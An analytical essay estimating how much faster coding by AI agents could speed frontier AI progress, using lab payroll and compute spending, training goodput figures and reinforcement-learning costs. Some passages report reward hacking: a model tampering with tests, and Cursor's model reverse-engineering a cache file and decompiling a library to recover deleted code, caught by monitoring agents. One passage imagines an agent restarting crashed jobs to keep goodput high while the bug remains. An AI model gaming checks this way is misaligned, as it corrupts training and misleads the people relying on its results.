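Suppose that algorithmic progress follows the Cobb-Douglas formula, Y = L^a × C^(1 − a), and that a lab can buy as much labor and compute as it wants at market prices. It spends $20 million on researchers and $80 million on compute for their experiments. If both exponents were 0.5, 1% more of either input would bring 0.5% more progress, but the extra labor would cost $0.2 million and the extra compute $0.8 million. The lab would do better to hire, and it would keep moving money from chips to people until it spent the same on both. It has nothing left to gain from moving money when

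a / (labor bill) = (1 − a) / (compute bill)

which means that labor's share of the total equals a. A lab that has settled on $20 million and $80 million must have a labor exponent of 0.2.

### Payroll and chips at two labs

Epoch AI broke down the spending of three AI companies but couldn't separate out Anthropic's staff costs. Anthropic disclosed them in November 2026, in an amended version of its filing to go public. It spent $1.7 billion on employee compensation in the third quarter, or $106,920 per employee per month, according to *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). That works out to about 5,300 employees at $1.28 million a year each.

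The payroll figure almost certainly includes stock. Anthropic reported a 15% operating margin for the quarter, excluding stock pay and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). On $17 billion of revenue, that margin is a profit of about $2.5 billion, compared with an actual operating loss of $567 million. Subtracting the donation charge from the $3.1 billion difference leaves roughly $1.1 billion of stock pay, about two thirds of the payroll. The remaining $0.6 billion is about $450,000 a year per employee, which is believable for salaries and benefits.

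Josh You estimated that compute cost nearly $10 billion in the same quarter. If about two thirds of that went to research and development, as in the first half of the year, R&D compute cost $6.7 billion and payroll was 20% of the combined cost. Some employees might count the donation match as pay, which would raise payroll to $3.7 billion and its share to 36%.

The staff figures for OpenAI are rougher. According to *AI Leadership Makes for a Difficult Balance Sheet*, The Information "guesstimated" in mid-2024 that the company's 1,500 employees cost $1.5 billion a year including stock, based on a source at OpenAI and open job listings. Using Epoch AI's figure of $5 billion for that year's R&D compute, payroll would be 23% of the combined total. TechSpot later reported, from data that OpenAI shared with investors, that stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per worker across about 4,000 staff.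 If that is one year's pay, it totals about $6 billion before salaries, compared with projected R&D compute spending of about $9 billion for 2025.

| | Staff pay | R&D compute | Labor's share | Labor's share if half the pay goes to research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $1.5 billion | $5 billion | 23% | 13% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $6 billion (stock only) | $9 billion | 40% | 25% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $1.7 billion | about $6.7 billion | 20% | 11% |

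The last column counts only half of payroll because payroll also covers salespeople, lawyers and everyone else. Half is only an illustration, since nobody outside the labs knows the true fraction. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running OpenAI's models from August to December 2025 included $1 billion of staff pay. Stock pay at $6 billion a year would be $2.5 billion over those five months, so Epoch AI probably left out the pay of people who develop new models. If the other $1.5 billion went to them, labor's share of R&D spending was about 29%.

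The accounts suggest a labor exponent somewhere between 0.1 and 0.4. All of these estimates are below Greenblatt's 0.55, and most are below the 0.3 he called somewhat plausible. With an exponent of 0.2 and fixed experiment compute, a lab whose staff worked four times as fast would make algorithmic progress 1.32 times as fast and overall progress 1.21 times as fast. Doubling the rate of overall progress would require staff to work almost 100 times as fast. If "uplift" meant serial labor acceleration, Anthropic's estimate for Mythos Preview implied an exponent of about 0.25, which is roughly consistent with the company's spending.

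### Bills and bottlenecks

The calculation depends on labs paying market prices and buying as much as they like, and neither is quite true. In 2024, Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, charged it about $10.30 an hour for an eight-GPU server, compared with a public price of $13.64 on a three-year plan. If the discount also covered research, OpenAI's research compute would have cost about $6.6 billion at the public price, and labor's share would fall from 23% to 18%.

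Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on the donation charge and on $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts, according to the filing quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A lab deciding whether to buy one more chip or hire one more researcher faces the short-term price of chips. Suppose that price is 1.5 times the long-term one. The half of the $10 billion compute bill spent under long-term contracts would then be $7.5 billion at the short-term price, which would raise the whole bill to $12.5 billion and lower labor's share from 20% to 17%.

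Anthropic may also have been unable to get all the chips it wanted at any reasonable price. In the second quarter, its revenue was nearly 15 times as large as a year earlier, while its compute costs were only four times as large (Parekh 2026, in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*). But the growth in demand came from customers, so the premium shows that chips were scarce for the company as a whole and is only indirect evidence that they were scarce for experiments.

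On the labor side, the error runs the other way. There are few experienced frontier researchers, and a lab that wants more of them may have to raise pay for the ones it already has. If adding 10% to the staff meant paying everyone 5% more, each extra researcher would cost the lab about 1.5 times the average wage. Anthropic's 20% would then correspond to an exponent of about 0.28. Accounting also makes payroll figures harder to interpret. Companies generally record stock at its value on the day they grant it, so when a company's valuation is rising fast, its payroll mixes old grants recorded at low values with new ones recorded at higher values.

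The cost of running AI agents could also be counted as labor. AI-driven research took about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute in one July week. If that share held for the quarter and all of it went to running agents, the company spent about $0.8 billion on them, which its accounts list as compute. Counting that spending as labor instead raises labor's share from 20% to 30%. Together, the two adjustments to labor would bring Anthropic closer to Greenblatt's number, but only if nearly all of its payroll went to research, which is unlikely.

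Even a perfectly measured labor share describes only the present mix of spending. Under Cobb-Douglas, labor's share stays the same however cheap AI makes labor. With σ at 0.5, a fourfold fall in the cost of a given amount of research labor halves the ratio of labor spending to compute spending, which would lower labor's share from 20% to about 11%. Cheaper chips would push the share back up. OpenAI's share seems to have risen between 2024 and 2025, but that comparison relies on a journalist's guess for one year and an investor document for the other, and the price of OpenAI's stock was climbing during that period. Anthropic has committed to $69.8 billion of compute and infrastructure payments by the end of September 2027, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). If two thirds of that went to R&D, payroll would need to grow from $6.8 billion to about $11.6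 billion a year to keep labor's share at 20%.

### The billion-dollar recruit

Average employee costs come from company accounts, but the largest reported pay packages for researchers do not. Meta recruited heavily in 2025 for a new superintelligence lab, and one recruit had a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. That person left in September 2026 after one year, as Kabir notes. Packages this large normally pay out over several years and often depend on the recruit staying, so someone who leaves after one year has probably collected a fraction of the headline amount. An offer that a researcher turns down costs the lab nothing. Reported offers are therefore better evidence of what a lab was willing to promise than of what it paid.

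The confirmed averages are still very high, and they show that high pay extends well beyond a few stars, but they don't show how unevenly pay is distributed. If 20 people at OpenAI each received $50 million in stock, they would account for $1 billion of the $6 billion total, and the other 3,980 would average about $1.26 million.

A billion dollars would keep about 57,000 H100s running for a year at $2 per chip-hour, and it is more than two and a half times Epoch AI's central estimate for the cost of GPT-4.5's final training run. Anyone who thinks experiments limit progress has to explain why a company would spend that much on one person, and anyone who thinks talent is the limit has to explain why Anthropic spends about four times as much on R&D compute as on its entire payroll.

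A lab can pay a very high price for one researcher and still spend more on compute than on staff. The high price means that one more person of that quality would add a lot, while the larger compute bill means that a 1% increase in compute would add more than a 1% increase in staff. Anthropic has about $5 million of R&D compute a year for each employee, and someone who decides how to use thousands of chips can be worth far more than someone who decides how to use eight.

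At a lab that spends $5 billion a year on R&D compute, a recruit who costs $250 million a year, or $1 billion over four years, is worth the money if her judgment adds as much as 5% more chips would. At a lab that spends $500 million, she would have to add as much as 50% more chips. Davidson's eight researchers expected a sixfold gain from a whole staff as good as the lab's best researcher, so 5% from one outstanding person doesn't seem absurd. On this account, large compute budgets are part of the reason pay is so high, and the two should rise together.

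### Taste, secrets and coding

Still, a lab can pay a researcher for reasons that have little to do with how much research she will do. A recruit from a rival knows which methods worked there and, often more usefully, which ones failed. She can't legally bring code or documents, but she can keep her new colleagues from spending months on dead ends. A single method with a 1.2x compute multiplier would save $65 million on a $390 million training run. If the new lab would otherwise have spent experiment compute searching for that method, she saves part of that compute too, though the lab still has to check that the method works in its own models.

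This kind of pay shows that a person can replace some experiment compute. But the saving comes from experiments that another lab has already run, so it helps a lab that is behind catch up and does little for the frontier as a whole. The saving also shrinks as methods change. The early departure of Meta's recruit is consistent with this, but it has many other possible explanations.

A lab might also pay a researcher more than her own contribution justifies because losing her would set a rival back, and the rival might pay more to keep her. A famous researcher may attract other recruits or reassure investors. These motives raise pay without raising the labor exponent, so the payroll share overstates how much labor contributes to progress. The size of the overstatement is unknown, but these motives probably matter more for a few celebrated hires than for 5,300 employees.

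When a lab offers a researcher hundreds of millions of dollars, it is paying for research taste rather than coding speed, since by 2026 it could get most of its code from agents. Coding tools add to taste only indirectly, by giving researchers more time to think and more results to learn from. Such high pay therefore suggests that the scarce part of research labor is the part these tools don't speed up, which is a reason to expect less from faster coding. Taste may not stay scarce, since Claude Opus 5.5 used chips more efficiently than the best human experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, but directing a frontier lab's experiments is a different job from the small tasks in those tests.

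The spending shares also change the result of Kwa's example, in which a tenfold coding speedup makes researchers about 3.2 times as productive. With a labor exponent of 0.2, algorithmic progress is about 1.26 times as fast and overall progress about 1.17 times as fast, which is in the range Amodei gave in February 2026. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, they are 1.88 and 1.59 times as fast, respectively.

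## Compute lost to bugs, failures and restarts

A lab's compute bill covers every chip-hour, including hours when the chips do nothing useful. If Anthropic's R&D compute cost $6.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, each 1% of it cost $67 million, about what the company paid 200 average employees. Engineers who recover a few percent of wasted chip time can easily save a lab more than it pays them, and coding tools that speed them up could ease the limits on both compute and labor.

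The usual measure of this waste is goodput, the share of a training job's elapsed time that goes into useful new training. A job that takes 100 days to do 90 days' worth of training has a goodput of 90%.

### How a training run loses time

In most large pre-training runs, thousands of chips work in lockstep. Each computes its part of a step, the chips exchange results, and none can start the next step until the slowest has finished. If one chip fails, the whole job stops. Software or an engineer replaces the faulty machine, reloads the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and repeats the steps since then. Roughly,

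goodput = 1 − (time lost per failure) / (time between failures)

Suppose a job saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, takes 10 minutes to restart and fails every three hours. The average failure loses 15 minutes of work and takes up 25 minutes including the restart, so goodput is 86%. Adding chips makes failures more frequent because more parts can break.

Some failures produce no error message. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) describes jobs that hang and may write nothing to their logs until a time limit of 30 or 60 minutes runs out. One hang took more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand. A machine can also keep working slowly and hold up all the others. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an estimate that network problems of this kind affect 40–50% of large training jobs and slow them by 15–35% on average. Goodput doesn't capture this slowdown because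 the chips keep running.

In silent data corruption, a faulty chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error. The chips combine their results after every step, so one wrong number can spread to the whole model. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Meta in which 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly spiked. Numerical errors interrupted Meta's 32,000-chip job 37 times. Engineers traced all the interruptions to seven machines, but each investigation took several hours to several days.

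Training can also diverge on healthy hardware, usually because of the model's design, the data or the settings. When the loss shoots up, engineers go back to an earlier checkpoint and change something. Bugs that degrade the model without stopping the run can last longest. *Numbat* (2026) describes a small training run that sat at about a fifth of its target score for a day and a half before a person noticed. Nothing had crashed and the loss was still falling. Three pieces of code that each looked plausible alone had combined to freeze the training.

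### Goodput from 2021 to 2026

Meta trained OPT-175B, a model about the size of GPT-3, on 992 chips in late 2021. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones over two months. When the loss diverged, they lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. They also tried a simpler optimizer mid-run, but progress stalled and they switched back.

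Meta published the 114-page logbook its on-call engineers kept while training OPT-175B. The reference page *OPT-175B* estimates that the training job was running 52–59% of the time, based on the amount of arithmetic the model needed, the chips' speed and the length of the run. The estimate uses the best speed Meta reported, so uptime was higher if the chips were usually slower.

Google raised the goodput of its largest Gemini job from 85% to 97%, according to *Gemini* (2023), by keeping spare copies of the model in the chips' memory instead of reloading it from storage. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports goodput above 90% for Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which was trained on 16,000 chips. Over 54 days the job stopped 466 times, or about every 2.8 hours, so each interruption wasted at most 17 minutes on average. Only three needed significant manual work. Most of the improvement since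 OPT-175B therefore came before coding agents worked well.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google's chips were computing 93.4% of the time during the model's training. About 4.5% of the steps were repeats or rollbacks for debugging, which left about 89% of the time for useful training. Hardware failed several times an hour, but each failure delayed training by tens of seconds because the system continued with fewer chips. Otherwise, the job would have waited ten minutes or more for replacements.

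Meta's job on 32,000 chips had a goodput (the share of time spent on useful training) of 95–97%, but the same recovery method is much less efficient on larger clusters. On 100,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes and measured recovery times of up to 10 minutes, which would leave 44% of the time for training. They therefore divided the cluster into groups that each train a full copy of the model, so that a failure stops only one group. This cut the stall to about 3 minutes and raised the calculated goodput to 80%.

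| Training run | Year of account | Chips | Goodput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, OPT-175B | 2022 | about 1,000 | 52–59% (outside estimate) |
| Google, largest Gemini job | 2023 | not stated | 97% |
| Meta, Llama 3 405B | 2024 | 16,000 | above 90% |
| ByteDance, three-month job | 2025 | 9,600 | 97% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | several pods of 8,960 | about 89% |
| Meta, recurring job | 2026 | 32,000 | 95–97% |
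| Meta, old recovery method | 2026 | about 100,000 | 44% (calculated) |
| Meta, new recovery method | 2026 | about 100,000 | 80% (calculated) |

Some reports on open models give even higher figures. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) gives 98.48% availability on tens of thousands of chips, and *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) gives weekly uptime above 99%. These figures probably overstate goodput, because a cluster can be available while it repeats old steps or trains on corrupted numbers.

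A well-run job on 10,000 to 30,000 chips now typically has a goodput of about 90–97%. The true average may be lower, since companies mostly write about runs that went well. There are too few published figures for 100,000-chip jobs to establish a typical goodput.

OpenAI doesn't give a goodput figure for its own runs, but it describes removing one large source of failures. According to its *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026), one broken network link could previously crash a job or stall it for many seconds. The company's new network protocol spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths and stops using any path that fails. Links between switches now sometimes fail several times a minute without measurably slowing pre-training. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, by Araujo, Chow and colleagues, explains that very small teams run these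 networks and can't fix each failure by hand.

### GPT-4.5's slow start

A run can have high goodput and still waste most of its compute if every step is slow. In a talk quoted on the reference page *GPT-4.5*, members of OpenAI's team said they trained that model across several clusters because no single cluster had enough chips. Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, said the software was "at the edge of what we could keep up with". After the team fixed a few problems during the run, performance rose sharply, and the expected time to finish fell from "two years" to something realistic. If the two years were meant literally and Epoch AI's estimate of 90 to 165 days for the run is right, the fixes made it at least four times as fast.

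The GPT-4.5 team was also trying to find the cause of an error that appeared only once every hundred to thousand steps. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes a bug in torch.sum, a standard routine for adding numbers, that caused silent errors and took extensive debugging to find. OpenAI used its own code for most operations and standard routines only in rare cases, so a short, small test could easily have missed the bug. It would also have missed problems caused by connecting several clusters.

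### One-time and lasting gains

The value of recovered compute depends on whether it goes into the final training run or into experiments. The following figures are illustrative.

If a lab raises the goodput of its final training run from 80% to 90%, the same chips do 1.125 times as much useful training (0.9/0.8). If better algorithms triple efficiency every year, they provide a gain of that size in about six weeks. The goodput gain carries over to later runs as long as goodput stays at 90%, but it happens only once. Going from 90% to 100% would add only another 1.11x.

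Suppose that 30% of the lab's experiment compute goes to invalid experiments, for example because bugs keep jobs from testing the intended ideas. If the lab cuts this to 15%, its useful experiment compute grows by a factor of 0.85/0.70, or about 1.2. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 on experiment compute, algorithmic progress becomes about 1.09 times as fast. This speedup lasts as long as the invalid share stays at 15%. If algorithmic progress is otherwise 3x a year, the speedup gives an extra factor of 1.10 after one year and overtakes the one-time gain from the final run after about 14 months.

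Raising goodput from 80% to 90% on the chips used for experiments would also bring a lasting gain, making algorithmic progress about 1.05 times as fast. Hardware faults matter less for short jobs, though. In one cluster covered by *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), only 6.7% of evaluation jobs, which test finished models, ran into errors, and none of those errors came from a failed GPU. Small experiments probably lose more compute to bugs in their code than to hardware faults.

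Labs don't normally publish the share of their experiments that turn out to be invalid, so the 30% figure is a guess. Estimates for bug-free work from Forethought's interviewees imply that bugs waste about 5% to 80% of the time spent on experiments.

### What faster coding can recover

Meta's numbers are the best evidence that engineering can loosen the compute limit. With the old recovery method, 100,000 chips would do the useful work of 44,000 perfectly reliable ones. The 32,000-chip cluster did the work of about 31,000, so tripling the number of chips would have increased useful training only 1.4 times. With the new method, it increases useful training 2.6 times. Salpekar and colleagues achieved this gain with software. Google called its two main improvements for Gemini 2.5 "relatively simple to implement" because a single program controls all the chips. Coding agents should help with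 work like this.

But goodput cannot exceed 100%, so a lab that wastes 30% of its experiment compute could get at most 1.43x as much useful compute by eliminating the waste, which would make algorithmic progress 1.17 times as fast. If its experiment compute triples every year, buying chips provides the same gain in about four months. Much of the engineering also only restores goodput the lab lost by scaling up, as in the example from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, and engineers will have to repeat it for every larger cluster.

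Coding speed isn't always the bottleneck in this work either. OpenAI spent two years developing its network protocol with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia, and the protocol runs on new network hardware. Full-scale tests also take a lot of compute. Salpekar and colleagues wanted to repeat their recovery measurements on 100,000 chips to average out noise, but couldn't spare the chips.

There is also less routine repair work left for agents to take over than the number of failures suggests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning deployment in which software resolved 89 of 99 recorded failures without human help. The hard cases remain, such as silent corruption or a rare error partway through a run. An agent that can read logs continuously might help a great deal with these, but the published accounts don't measure that.

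More code also creates more opportunities for mistakes. Wan and colleagues classified a month of incidents in ByteDance's large jobs, covering hangs, illegal memory access and invalid numbers. Engineers' code or configuration caused 47 of the 92 incidents, and infrastructure caused the rest. The paper also warns that small tests can't catch some of the errors that new code introduces into long runs. Most of the 47 incidents were illegal memory accesses, which stop the job. Errors that let the job continue, like those in *Numbat*, do more harm because researchers may draw conclusions from the faulty results.

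Changing a running job's code loses compute even when the new code is correct. ByteDance's engineers stopped jobs 9,582 times in three months to change code or data. On about 16,000 chips, an ordinary restart took nearly 13 minutes, which costs about $7,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The company's faster method took about a minute. Engineers who can write improvements faster will want to interrupt running jobs more often, so they need restarts this quick.

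At Anthropic, the amount of code has grown much faster than the number of people who can read it. If more unread code raised the share of invalid experiments from 30% to 40%, useful experiment compute would fall by 14% and algorithmic progress would slow by about 7%. Under Greenblatt's formula, all research labor would have to become 13% faster to make up for that. There isn't good evidence that agents' code has had this effect. ByteDance's figures are from 2025, and people make the same kinds of mistakes.

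Automatic checks can catch many of these errors. After its failed run, *Numbat* added a check that compares a new run with a trusted one as training proceeds, and its later run passed all 1,403 comparisons. Agents can write such checks with little effort, but only for errors someone thinks to look for. A new method may also have no trusted run to compare with. OpenAI's team described GPT-4.5's rare error as "very easy to dismiss", and found its cause because they did not ignore it. An agent told only to keep a job running could restart it after every crash, which would keep goodput high but leave the bug in place.

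## Post-training work and the labor it needs

Most of the failures above happened in pre-training. Post-training then turns a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions, solves problems and uses tools. It involves many more small jobs than pre-training, and staff write new code for most of them, so coding agents could plausibly help more here than anywhere else in a frontier lab.

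### Learning from graded attempts

Much of the work goes into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Each task has a prompt, an environment the model can act on while it works, and a grader, which is usually a program that checks the result. In a typical coding task, the environment is a copy of a real software project with a bug in it, the prompt is a request to fix the bug, and the grader runs the project's tests.

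DeepSeek published its scoring rule in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its model answers each question 16 times, and answer i gets the weight

A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 scores) / (standard deviation of the 16 scores)

where r_i is the answer's own score. Training makes answers with positive weights more likely and answers with negative weights less likely. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, leaving aside a separate reward for layout. If four of the 16 are right, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +3.87. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

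Staff therefore have to match the difficulty of the tasks to the model's ability. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups, frontier labs and newer labs for Epoch AI's *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (January 2026). Several wanted the model to solve a new task at least 2–3% of the time. At a 2% success rate, a batch of 16 attempts has a 28% chance of containing at least one success, and a batch of 64 has about a 73% chance. One person suggested discarding a task once the model solves it around 70% of the time, so someone has to keep supplying harder ones.

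The rule also makes a bad grader more damaging. Suppose 15 honest attempts at a hard task fail and the sixteenth passes by tampering with the tests. That attempt gets the full +3.87, more than twice the weight of a right answer on the easier question. Researchers call this kind of exploit "reward hacking", and the people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to it as the most important sign of quality.

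### Which steps are mostly code

| Work | What staff produce | Share that is programming |
|---|---|---|
| Building environments | Working copies of code projects, websites and office software | Most |
| Writing tasks | Goals that are hard, realistic and checkable | Little |
| Writing and repairing graders | Tests, answer checkers, scoring guides | Much, but finding the loopholes means reading attempts |
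| Preparing data | Example solutions, pairs of better and worse answers | Much, apart from deciding what counts as good |
| Tuning rewards | The balance between competing goals | Little, since most of the effort goes into runs and their results |
| Running evaluations | Scores on problems kept out of training | Most, apart from interpreting the scores |

The shares are rough judgments, but DeepSeek's account gives an idea of the work. Its model had started mixing languages within a single answer, so the team added a reward, a one-line formula, for the proportion of words in the right language. They tested this on a much smaller model, where math scores held up and coding scores fell slightly. To keep its evaluations fair, the team also removed about six million texts from the pre-training data that might contain math test questions, and this was almost entirely programming work.

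Trying out a task takes little compute. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) estimates that the average attempt at a frontier task uses about 100,000 tokens, and prices them at the $15 per million that xAI charged for Grok 4, so 64 attempts cost $96. By comparison, an eight-chip pre-training ablation costs about $400 a day, and a trial run with a tenth of GPT-4.5's compute costs about $39 million. Testing a new reward requires a training run, but the run can start from a finished base model.

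### What environments cost and what limits them

Barber and Denain heard prices of $200 to $2,000 for most tasks and occasionally $20,000 for a complex software task. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one person mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. Specialized startups sell environments, as do older data-labeling companies such as Surge and Mercor, which can staff a project quickly. Labs also build their own, and one founder said labs had recently been doing substantially more of this.

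In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. This is small next to the roughly $19 billion that Barber and Denain give for OpenAI's projected R&D compute in 2026, but it would pay mostly for labor that doesn't appear in a lab's payroll. Adding $250 million a quarter to Anthropic's $1.7 billion payroll would raise labor's share of the combined cost from 20% to about 23%.

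Labor's share can be much higher for a single task. Erdil and colleagues expected attempts to reach 500,000 tokens by about August 2026. With 64 attempts per task, compute costs $480 per task for one training run and $2,400 for five. They took the 64 from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's paper gives 16, which would lower the compute cost of five runs to $600. If a task's purchase price is $200 to $2,000, labor makes up 8–45% of the total with 64 attempts and 25–77% with 16. If labs minimize costs, the labor exponent for this work could therefore be well above the 0.2 that Anthropic's overall accounts suggest. The estimate is rough because the purchase price includes the seller's profit and the compute price includes xAI's.

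Erdil and colleagues conclude that labs should pay thousands of dollars per task. Their company, Mechanize, sells tasks, so it has a financial interest in that conclusion, but their basic reasoning is still sound. Tasks and compute are complements, so a lab that spends $2,400 of compute on a $100 task probably wastes much of that compute.

The people who make environments mostly complained about quality control. One founder called maintaining quality while scaling the number one bottleneck and said that finding experts is easier than managing them. A researcher at a newer lab worried about contractors who let language models do the work. Another founder said that knowledge of the field and skill at prompting matter more for creating tasks than machine-learning skill. Coding tools may have made quality worse. A lab researcher complained that people "vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful",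 meaning they let AI write a copy of a site without checking it properly.

### DeepSeek-R1's $294,000

The best-documented example of a large gain from a small run is DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero, starting from the base version of DeepSeek-V3 and using math, coding and logic problems graded by fixed rules. During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American high-school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours.

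The supplement to the journal paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), puts the cost of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at $202,000, assuming $2 per chip-hour. Creating training examples cost another $10,000, and the stages that produced the more readable R1 cost $82,000, for a total of $294,000. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* puts the cost of pre-training DeepSeek-V3 at about $5.3 million, so R1-Zero's reinforcement learning cost about 4% as much. It consisted of about 5.3 million graded attempts, at less than 4 cents each.

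The $294,000 excludes salaries and the earlier experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model that gave DeepSeek the confidence to train the full-size one. The run also relied on the base model's pre-training text, which DeepSeek says contained a great deal of math and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model could therefore already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning trained it to favor the good ones.

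### Why faster coding could matter most here

Many people can build environments in parallel, and two similar coding tasks can both be useful, unlike two copies of the same discovery. Feedback also comes quickly, because the current model can try a new task the same day. Cursor, which makes a code editor, improves its own Composer coding models based on how users respond and can ship a new version as often as every five hours.

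Agents can also build the environments. *Bootstrapping Composer with autoinstall* (Jain, Warner and Zhai) describes how Composer 1.5 prepared training environments for Composer 2. One agent reads a software project, proposes ten commands that should work once the project is set up correctly, and describes their expected output. Another agent gets three of the commands and tries to make them run, creating missing files or fake database tables where necessary. If it fails five times, the system discards the environment. On one large blockchain project, the agent failed to start a test application, then succeeded on the next try by creating a mock user.

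Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for the next version, according to its *Introducing Composer 2.5*. In one method, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model in training has to rebuild it. The program's existing tests check the rebuilt feature, so nobody has to write a grader. This goes against Erdil and colleagues' prediction that labs would move away from mass-produced tasks, although Cursor builds its tasks from real code and isn't a frontier lab.

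The extra tasks brought more reward hacking. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and reverse-engineered its format to recover the deleted code. In another, it decompiled a library to reconstruct what was missing. Cursor caught both with monitoring agents, so agents helped address the hacking as well as supply the tasks. It isn't clear how much of Composer's improvement came from the extra tasks, because Cursor also scaled up training and changed its methods.

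### Bigger runs, smaller returns

R1 is a poor guide to how much compute reinforcement learning uses today. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that until reasoning methods arrived around September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Since then, by one estimate it cites, labs have been able to scale post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to an equal amount in eight months. Epoch AI expected growth that fast to end within about a year.

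Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, say that major capability gains now come from more reinforcement learning compute. The most recent figures are from Cursor, whose Composer 1.5 used over 20 times as much reinforcement learning as the first Composer. Cursor says on its product page that 85% of Composer 2.5's compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning on top of an open model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If the other 15% is what Moonshot spent on the base model, Cursor used more than five times as much. The 85% includes some further pre-training, and a frontier lab that pre-trains its own models probably spends a smaller share of its compute on post-training. Cursor, whose work is mostly post-training, said when it announced a partnership with SpaceX that it had been "bottlenecked by compute".

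Tests take more compute when runs are larger. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI built GPT-5 on a smaller model than GPT-4.5 partly because it didn't have enough data, or enough compute or time for experiments, to post-train a model as large as GPT-4.5. Faster coding could help with the data, but much less with the experiments.

The early gains from reinforcement learning also needed relatively little extra compute because it started as a small share of the total, an advantage that disappears as that share grows. If a model uses 100 units of compute for pre-training and 1 for reinforcement learning, multiplying the reinforcement learning by 100 roughly doubles the total, from 101 units to 200. Multiplying it by 100 again raises the total about 50-fold, to 10,100. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses OpenAI's published charts to estimate that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times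 as much compute to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much compute on its answers.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the charts have no numbers on their compute axes and too few points to support the 10,000x figure. It argues that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since then, largely through better and more varied tasks. If so, the people and agents who build tasks are already replacing some compute. The budget arithmetic still holds, but each tenfold increase in compute may yield more than Ord expects.

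Ord gives another reason for pessimism in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). According to the paper, a model learns 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour from reinforcement learning than from pre-training, because a pass or fail carries at most one bit, however long the attempt was. Cursor has a partial remedy. When Composer 2.5 calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training system inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of available tools, and trains the model to act as it would have with the hint. The model learns more from each attempt this way, but devising the method depended on research taste at least as much as on coding speed.

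A lab also can't skip pre-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) divided fixed compute budgets between pre-training and reinforcement learning. For a model of 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. At small budgets, starting reinforcement learning earlier didn't make up for the weaker starting model. The models were tiny, but Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that better pre-training also led to better results from reinforcement learning at much larger scale.

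### Gains where grading is easy

DeepSeek's own test scores suggest how unevenly the gains can fall. The table compares R1 with the finished chat version of DeepSeek-V3.

| Test | What it measures | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition math | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces | Competition programming (rating) | 1134 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 42.0% | 49.2% |
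| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 24.9% | 30.1% |
| IFEval | Following instructions exactly | 86.1% | 83.3% |

The large gains are in subjects where a program can check the answer. DeepSeek attributed its modest result on real software to a shortage of training data, which building environments faster could relieve. But more code helps less where no program can judge quality. DeepSeek used a trained model to grade helpfulness, and when it trained too long on that model's reward, the reward kept rising while programming scores fell. It therefore used that reward only in the last 400 steps of its final stage. Coding has a milder version of this problem, since many solutions pass the same tests but some are much better designed than others.

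Labs have since put much of their effort into extending reinforcement learning to new fields, such as office work. A lab makes a large early gain in each field when it first builds good tasks for it. Some of this progress is catching up, and it will slow as labs run out of easily graded fields, though nobody knows how many are left. Labs can reuse the environments for later models until the tasks become too easy.

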